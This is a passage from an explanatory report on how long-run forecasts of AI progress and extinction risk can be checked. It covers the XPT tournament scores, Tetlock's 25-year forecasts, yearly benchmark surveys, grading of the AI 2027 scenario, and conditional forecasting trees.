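The debate had weaknesses. In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another commenter says 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

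But better debate may not have helped much. FRI later brought together 22 people with even more extreme views, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director says that by the end they understood each other's arguments but had converged very little.

### What the test assumes

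Forecasters' track records might settle the matter if argument can't, but three conditions must hold. Scores on early questions must reflect skill more than luck. People who are skilled at early questions must also be better at distant ones. Finally, the skilled forecasters must lean towards one side of the distant question, because otherwise their skill gives no reason to prefer either side.

The XPT can already show whether forecasters who were more accurate in the short run gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, but not yet whether their skill lasts. Without knowing that, such a pattern would be hard to interpret. Over two or three years, a forecaster often does well by betting that nothing dramatic will happen, and the same habit produces low estimates of extinction risk. Accurate forecasters could therefore be less worried about AI simply because they have this habit, even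 if it is useless for judging the rest of the century.

### The scores on 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. FRI published the results that September and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

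| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. Each outcome was between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would be the right combined figure only if the outcomes were independent. They were far from independent, because faster progress in language models lay behind all of them, so the fair figure is probably closer to the two-to-four range than to 65.

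The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

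Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. That is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles on a bell curve, and it was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have beaten Finley for the same reason. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

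FRI then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

### Why accuracy and views on risk did not line up

A null result like this could mean that skill at short-run forecasting is unrelated to skill at judging existential risk, or that the test was too weak to detect a connection.

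Thirty-eight questions are not many for measuring one person's skill. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, but that evidence came from hundreds of questions. Luck in the scores pulls any correlation towards zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the variation in XPT scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. The observed correlation would then be half the true one, because the square root of a quarter is a half, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the XPT could easily have missed a modest relationship.

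Scores on the 38 questions did separate the participants from the public, but averaging over a whole group removes much of the luck that affects one person's score. The participants also differed less in skill from one another than from the public, since many had qualified as superforecasters by being accurate. Luck therefore accounts for more of the ranking among them.

The risk estimates are noisy too. A reader of the XPT report pointed out that members of the public gave extinction risk estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. An FRI employee replied that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

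Mixing subjects causes a different problem. Someone who generally expects technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture. In a combined score these results partly offset each other, which hides the trait most likely to affect a person's view of AI. Scoring the AI questions separately would avoid this, and on the four outcomes in the table it would favour the more worried group. But AI advanced faster than expected on all four, so a careful student of AI and a person who always expects rapid progress would both have done well. Telling them apart would require some questions on which AI progressed more slowly than expected.

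The most serious problem is that many of the questions had little to do with the disagreement. If both sides give an event a 30% chance, its outcome can't favour either of them. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the existential risks. The XPT report, as quoted by a reader of FRI's announcement, also describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI.

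Learning early how capable AI will become would still leave most of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Much of the argument in the tournament was about questions that benchmark scores do little to answer, such as whether an AI system could reach people in remote places, whether it would have any reason to kill them, and whether people would hand it control of critical systems.

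FRI's later project with 22 people looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the disagreement. The concerned group initially put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. According to Karger, the participants expected the best single question to close only about one percentage point of that gap. But the two sides agreed about much of the technology. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes, including extinction, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement is about when the danger arrives, which may remain unsettled for decades.

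In the XPT, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues favour a more psychological explanation in their 2025 paper, suggesting that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a bad score is less likely to embarrass them. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that worried participants honestly expect the danger to come late, in which case their short-run forecasts should look ordinary. The scores so far can't show which explanation is right.

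Other track records do not clearly favour the sceptics either. Another reader of FRI's announcement observed that several forecasters and groups that did well in recent public contests estimated a higher AI risk than the average superforecaster did. They also warned that the sample was tiny and that these people often know one another.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

This leaves open whether skill lasts over longer horizons. *How feasible is long range forecasting* says that nobody can know how fast superforecasters' accuracy would have fallen if their questions had covered much longer periods, but that the existing data are compatible with a fairly slow decline. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, where they scored forecasts from up to 25 years earlier.

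Tetlock collected the forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the second as experts on borders. Tetlock deliberately chose events that were uncommon but did happen, and asked for quick answers, at a rate of about one country a minute. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

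| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew how often these events would happen. Even so, the proliferation experts' error at 25 years was about half that of the base rate. They gave an average chance of 72% to cases where a country went nuclear and 9% to cases where it didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were well calibrated, and the experts' advantage came almost entirely from telling these cases apart. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India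 and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Border experts had no such advantage. Error on the border questions grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly better than the base rate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines more slowly where expertise already helps with short-range forecasts. They think the technical requirements for a bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession.

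This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is weaker than the statistics suggest. The test of the experts' advantage uses 126 combinations of country and period, yet only three countries became nuclear powers. The periods also overlap, which may make skill appear to last longer than it does. Pakistan's 1998 tests count as a success for the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997, so someone who was right about the next five years was already partly right about the next 25. The study also compares experts with non-experts and does not show that the individuals with the best 5-year scores went on to have the best 25-year scores. For the XPT, it gives some support to listening to people who know a subject well, provided that the subject has well-understood causes and past cases to learn from, and AI extinction has no past cases.

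The coarse probability scale is another obstacle. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, the XPT experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both have been recorded as zero, as were 65% of all the answers forecasters gave.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, the closest parallel to the XPT. Proliferation experts put it at 5% within ten years and non-experts at 13%. No one used such a weapon, so the experts scored better. For the century to 2097, however, the experts gave 40% and the non-experts 42%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who had been more accurate so far could not reduce the uncertainty about 2097, because the more accurate forecasters did not hold a different view of it.

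They also calculated how the ranking would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The experts, who had the better record, would have fallen behind the non-experts. Their average Brier score for the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85 instead of 0.01, compared with 0.73 for the non-experts.

### What the 2030 questions can add

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. FRI will then be able to compare the same people's accuracy over about two years and about eight, a direct test of lasting skill that the 25-year study lacks. If the two sets of scores hardly correlate, there will be little reason to rely on short-run accuracy when judging forecasts for 2100. A strong correlation would be encouraging, although eight years is only about a tenth of the time between the 2022 tournament and 2100.

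Some of the 2030 questions also divide the two groups. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A yes would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine, while a no would multiply the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91). Other questions cover the share of people in the workforce in rich countries and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. These reflect what AI is doing to the world more closely than a benchmark does, but they concern its economic effects more than its dangers.

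Participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the 2030 scores will show whose views of the future were most accurate then, but not how anyone's views have changed since. FRI planned to ask participants to revise their long-run forecasts in light of the short-run results, which would show, for example, whether superforecasters who were surprised by AI progress now see more risk.

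The extinction forecasts for 2030 will provide almost no evidence about whose long-run forecasts to trust, because humanity's survival until then will multiply the odds in favor of the superforecasters by only 1.0002.

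## Yearly forecasts of AI progress and the AI 2027 scenario, checked against events

Many people make yearly forecasts of the same AI benchmark scores and company revenues. The figures come out within months, and someone then grades the forecasts. This is the closest AI forecasting gets to daily rain forecasting, but the Philadelphia forecasters saw more outcomes in a week than the main survey of yearly AI forecasts produces in a year.

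### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a publisher of a newsletter on AI, about where the technology would stand at the end of the year. The research institute Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results, in collaboration with the organisers. The respondents were unusually worried about AI. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These were their forecasts for five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems:

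| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

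The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. This is a good record, given that one of the scores rose twentyfold that year.

The overall forecast was accurate partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was still open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from after it was about 10% too high.

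The benchmarks were also not measured consistently. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven tasks. For FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the starting score, while the final score came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own test of o3 gave about 19%.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were much further off. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8 times. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans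 to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI counted 906 of these ranges across the five benchmarks, revenue and public concern, and about 77% contained the answer. This is limited evidence of good calibration because the ranges cover only seven outcomes. The share that contained the answer varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench, and if AI companies had grown a little more slowly, many of the revenue ranges that missed would have been correct.

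The scores did not show whether to believe the people who expect human-level AI soon. On the benchmarks, respondents who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, a difference that was not statistically significant. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2.

People who expected human-level AI soon tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect scores to rise fast and still think human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. The respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that one might naively conclude from this that AI is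 on track for 2030. But the respondents who expected human-level AI later were also about right on benchmarks, so the same reasoning would put AI on track for their dates too.

### When the company being forecast decides the outcome

The survey also asked about dangerous abilities. In 2023 OpenAI had published a framework that rated its models' risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025:

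| Risk area | Change | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None |

On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The largest error was on weapons. Many respondents argued that AI would struggle to devise a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training in a relevant field, and respondents didn't expect this to happen within the year.

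Nobody can score forecasts on the persuasion question, because its only measure was OpenAI's persuasion rating, and OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. This is true whether or not AI became much better at changing people's minds that year.

A forecast of this kind depends on both what the model can do and what the company will admit. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance that a model acquires a dangerous ability, and a 50% chance that the company would then raise its rating. They should answer 30%. If the rating rises, they learn that 30% was probably too low, but not whether they had underrated the technology or the company's candour. Respondents ran into this problem on Cybench, a hacking test, as well. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks this is one reason their forecasts were too low.

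Outside organisations can take some of these measurements, but they can't always get the data. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, could not tell whether any company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary even more depending on who supplies them. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at four times on average. A study by METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities, found between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it. A forecast of a twofold speed-up would be far too low judged by Anthropic's survey and far too high judged by METR's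 study.

### Low forecasts from experts and superforecasters

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers with a strong interest in fast progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, is broader. Its members are leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists, staff of AI companies, superforecasters and members of the public, and they answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, in which the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more.

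The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score reached 94% in September 2026. Todd had joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, but he had forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon went out of date even faster. This time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a forecasting round that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours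 and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

Todd's October 2026 article scores 18 months of forecasts by several groups. It finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute had also found in the XPT that superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

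The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, though a quarter of the experts put it below 30%. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Even in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

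That September, AI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that Claude then shortened the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

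Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly. The best AI forecasting systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet they too have underestimated AI. Todd offers two explanations for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He also underrated small early gains in benchmark scores. When a score that starts near zero doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he tended to treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

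Todd's tally probably exaggerates the bias somewhat, because he made it before many of the deadlines had passed. If the question is whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2026, an unexpected success counts as soon as it happens, but an unexpected failure can't count until January 2027. This doesn't affect the largest misses, such as the one on FrontierMath, where the best score can't fall from 94% back to 32% by December.

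The same timing matters for a smaller set of forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026*, a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In each of five fields, the post gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task within the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. By mid-August, AI had clearly managed two of the five easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably managed one, producing research good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal, although critics doubted that AI could write the paper unaided. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

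The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than forecast. But the stated probabilities implied about four successes on the easier tasks and one on the harder tasks by December. By August there had been three successes on the easier tasks and one on the harder tasks, which is only slightly ahead of schedule. With ten tasks, it would be hard to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from one who was moderately too cautious.

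### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming early in 2027 and AI research soon afterwards, and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. A story like this can't have a Brier score, because it gives a single course of events instead of probabilities. The group grades it by comparing its speed with that of the real world, a method it sets out in four steps:

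1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will unfold.
2. Let some time pass.
3. See whether events are broadly following the account or have taken another course. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Shift the forecast for later events by the same proportion.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so on this measure alone events moved at about a third of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

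AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates that overall progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the rapid move from automated programming to superintelligence begins around January 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published, and ends 12 months later. At 65% of that pace, the move would begin after about 32 months (21/0.65), in December 2027, and end after 51 months, in July 2029. The group then moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years.

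The 65% depends heavily on how one averages the grades. There were 15 numerical predictions, and seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts only once, gives between 58% and 66%. Giving each prediction equal weight produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Applied to the scenario's dates, these figures give:

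| Pace | Start of the move to superintelligence | End |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as in the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% (median prediction) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% (mean prediction) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% (overall estimate) | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 58% (lowest average by category) | April 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of average moves the start by eleven months and the end by eighteen. The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because it is less certain about how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be. That is a good reason, but because the results vary so widely, anyone who uses this method should fix the weights before the outcomes are known.

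Some of the individual grades were also uncertain. METR's time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from AI Futures Project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The grade for AI's speed-up of research was poor largely because the group had revised its view of the starting point. When the group wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The group told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

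The group has regraded the scenario several times since. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, it kept its estimate of progress at 65% of the scenario's pace and inferred that AI would fully automate programming in 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They calculated that programming would be automated in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

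Part of this rise came from a change in what they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the scenario's worst misses. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85%, but the best real score was 74.5%. They also dropped older predictions about computing power, and separately estimated AI's effect on research inside companies and with publicly available tools. The 65% and the 70–90% therefore don't measure the same thing, though it makes sense to drop old predictions when asking how fast AI is moving now.

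*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also records errors that a single measure of pace can't capture. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a high priority, but neither seems to have happened. The largest error among the numerical predictions was in public concern about AI, although the authors suspect they chose a poor survey question to measure it. A single measure of pace is useful only while events roughly follow the scenario.

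The assessment changed again in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at under 4%.

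In nine months, the scenario went from looking too fast to looking too slow in one important respect. Some of the change must be real, since all the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments slow down. But the November figure compares a single measure at one company, while the earlier grades averaged many measures. The November figure also relies on an estimate whose upper end is more than twice its lower end.

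### What a year of results can correct

A repeated error in one direction is the most useful result, because AI forecasters can correct for it, much as meteorologists do. Those who underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and revenue can expect faster progress next time. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The LEAP panel apparently still had more to correct, judging by its forecasts of the METR time horizon in the spring of 2026.

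The size of the correction is harder to know. Expecting everything to go faster would have made the AI Digest forecasts worse for SWE-bench and for public concern. Forecasters can also correct only for the conditions that produced their errors. Those who learned from 2025 to expect revenue to grow nearly fivefold a year were observing a young industry, and their forecasts will be too high when growth slows.

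The outcomes are also closely correlated, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its table rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on a single general ability. If every pair of k outcomes has a correlation of r, their average is about as informative as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent outcomes. For five benchmarks and an illustrative correlation of 0.7, that is 5/3.8, or about 1.3. A year of benchmark results therefore gives forecasters little more information than a single result would, namely whether AI progressed faster or slower than they expected.

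Agreement between forecasting methods can mislead in the same way. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that similar dates for automated programming came from three methods, based on the METR time horizon, the speed-up of programmers and company revenue. Kokotajlo added that the grading of AI 2027 pointed to much the same period. However, the authors had chosen the inputs to all three methods themselves, and they admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. By November they had moved their forecasts substantially earlier.

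Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models answer nearly every question correctly, and FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. In a May 2026 newsletter, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, Greg Burnham argues that designers of new tests must give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or questions on which human experts still beat AI. Without easy grading, forecasters would lose the clear outcomes that make yearly verification possible, while longer tasks would make each result slower and more expensive to obtain. The AI Futures Project expects METR's time horizon to become harder to measure too as AI improves.

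None of these numbers measures harm, which is a more serious limitation. People can agree about them while disagreeing about the danger, as many did in the XPT. Success on technical questions also may not carry over to political ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Its technical forecasts, such as chatbots turning into agents, largely came true, but its political and cultural forecasts mostly did not. For example, it predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological camps and that AI persuasion would change people's political views. Nardo expects politics, geopolitics and culture to matter increasingly to how AI turns out, which would make a good record on capabilities a weaker guide than it used to be.

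Planned Obsolescence gives a related reason for caution. It did not automatically raise its probabilities of more extreme developments when milestones arrived early, because the milestones were chosen partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

The speed of AI progress still affects the risk, even though it doesn't measure harm. Lifland and colleagues argue that AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably share human aims. If they are right, there will be much less time to solve the problem if such an AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2040. Many sceptics give a low risk partly because they expect very capable AI to come late or not at all, so evidence of faster progress should change their forecasts.

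The survey after the XPT gives a sense of how much. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.225%, rising to 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Someone who shares those views and sees no risk unless it arrives by then must think there is a 22.5% chance that it will, since 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. If a few years of fast progress raised that 22.5% to 90%, their forecast of extinction would rise fourfold, to 0.9%. Further gains in benchmark scores, however fast, could not raise it above 1%.

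## Conditional trees: finding early questions that bear on extinction risk

Benchmark results arrive quickly and are easy to score, but many would hardly change anyone's forecast of extinction. In 2023 FRI collected questions about AI from public forecasting sites. The one with the most traders on Manifold, a prediction market, was about films made by AI and had attracted 1,023 people. When FRI asked superforecasters how the answer would affect their forecasts of human extinction from AI, the effect was zero to two decimal places.

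A good record on such questions may indicate general forecasting skill, but the answers don't inform the long-run forecast. McCaslin and colleagues therefore looked for questions that resolve fairly soon and whose answers should also change a forecast for 2100. They asked experts to propose these questions, then measured how much each answer would matter to other forecasters.

### How FRI built the trees

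A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might come before some long-run outcome. Each event splits the tree into two branches, one where it happens and one where it doesn't, and each branch ends in a revised probability of the outcome. The outcome here was the one from the XPT, AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The work took from May 2022 to October 2023 and had four steps:

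1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, one at a time, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction and then named events, usually by 2030, that would raise it a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening in the interviewee's own view. They chose the best one, said what their probability of extinction would be if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions.
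2. FRI's staff turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions with rules for resolving them.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. FRI used these quick answers, and the guesses of colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to pick a shortlist. It also added two questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the ratings, as a check.
4. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They estimated how likely the event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts answered random selections of three or six questions.

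The superforecasters eventually rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

FRI found the experts through its funders and contacts, so they were not a representative sample of their field. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. The superforecasters who rated the questions all put it below 1%, with an average of 0.25%.

### The value of an answer

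McCaslin and colleagues define the value of information as the improvement that a forecaster expects in their logarithmic score on the long-run question from learning the answer to the early one. Call the early event C and the long-run outcome U. If someone's probability of U moves from p to q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much worse they would expect to score if they believed q but went on reporting p. The value of information averages the change over both possible answers:

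Value = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the probability of U if C happens. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the same calculation in code, using base-10 logarithms.

Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. They put the risk of extinction at 10% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't.

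1. Their overall risk must be 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.04, or 4%. Any other figure would contradict their other answers.
2. If the event happens, the risk moves from 4% to 10%, and D is 0.1 log(0.10/0.04) + 0.9 log(0.90/0.96) = 0.0146.
3. If it doesn't happen, the risk falls from 4% to 2.5%, and D is 0.025 log(0.025/0.04) + 0.975 log(0.975/0.96) = 0.0015.
4. The value is 0.2 × 0.0146 + 0.8 × 0.0015 = 0.0041.

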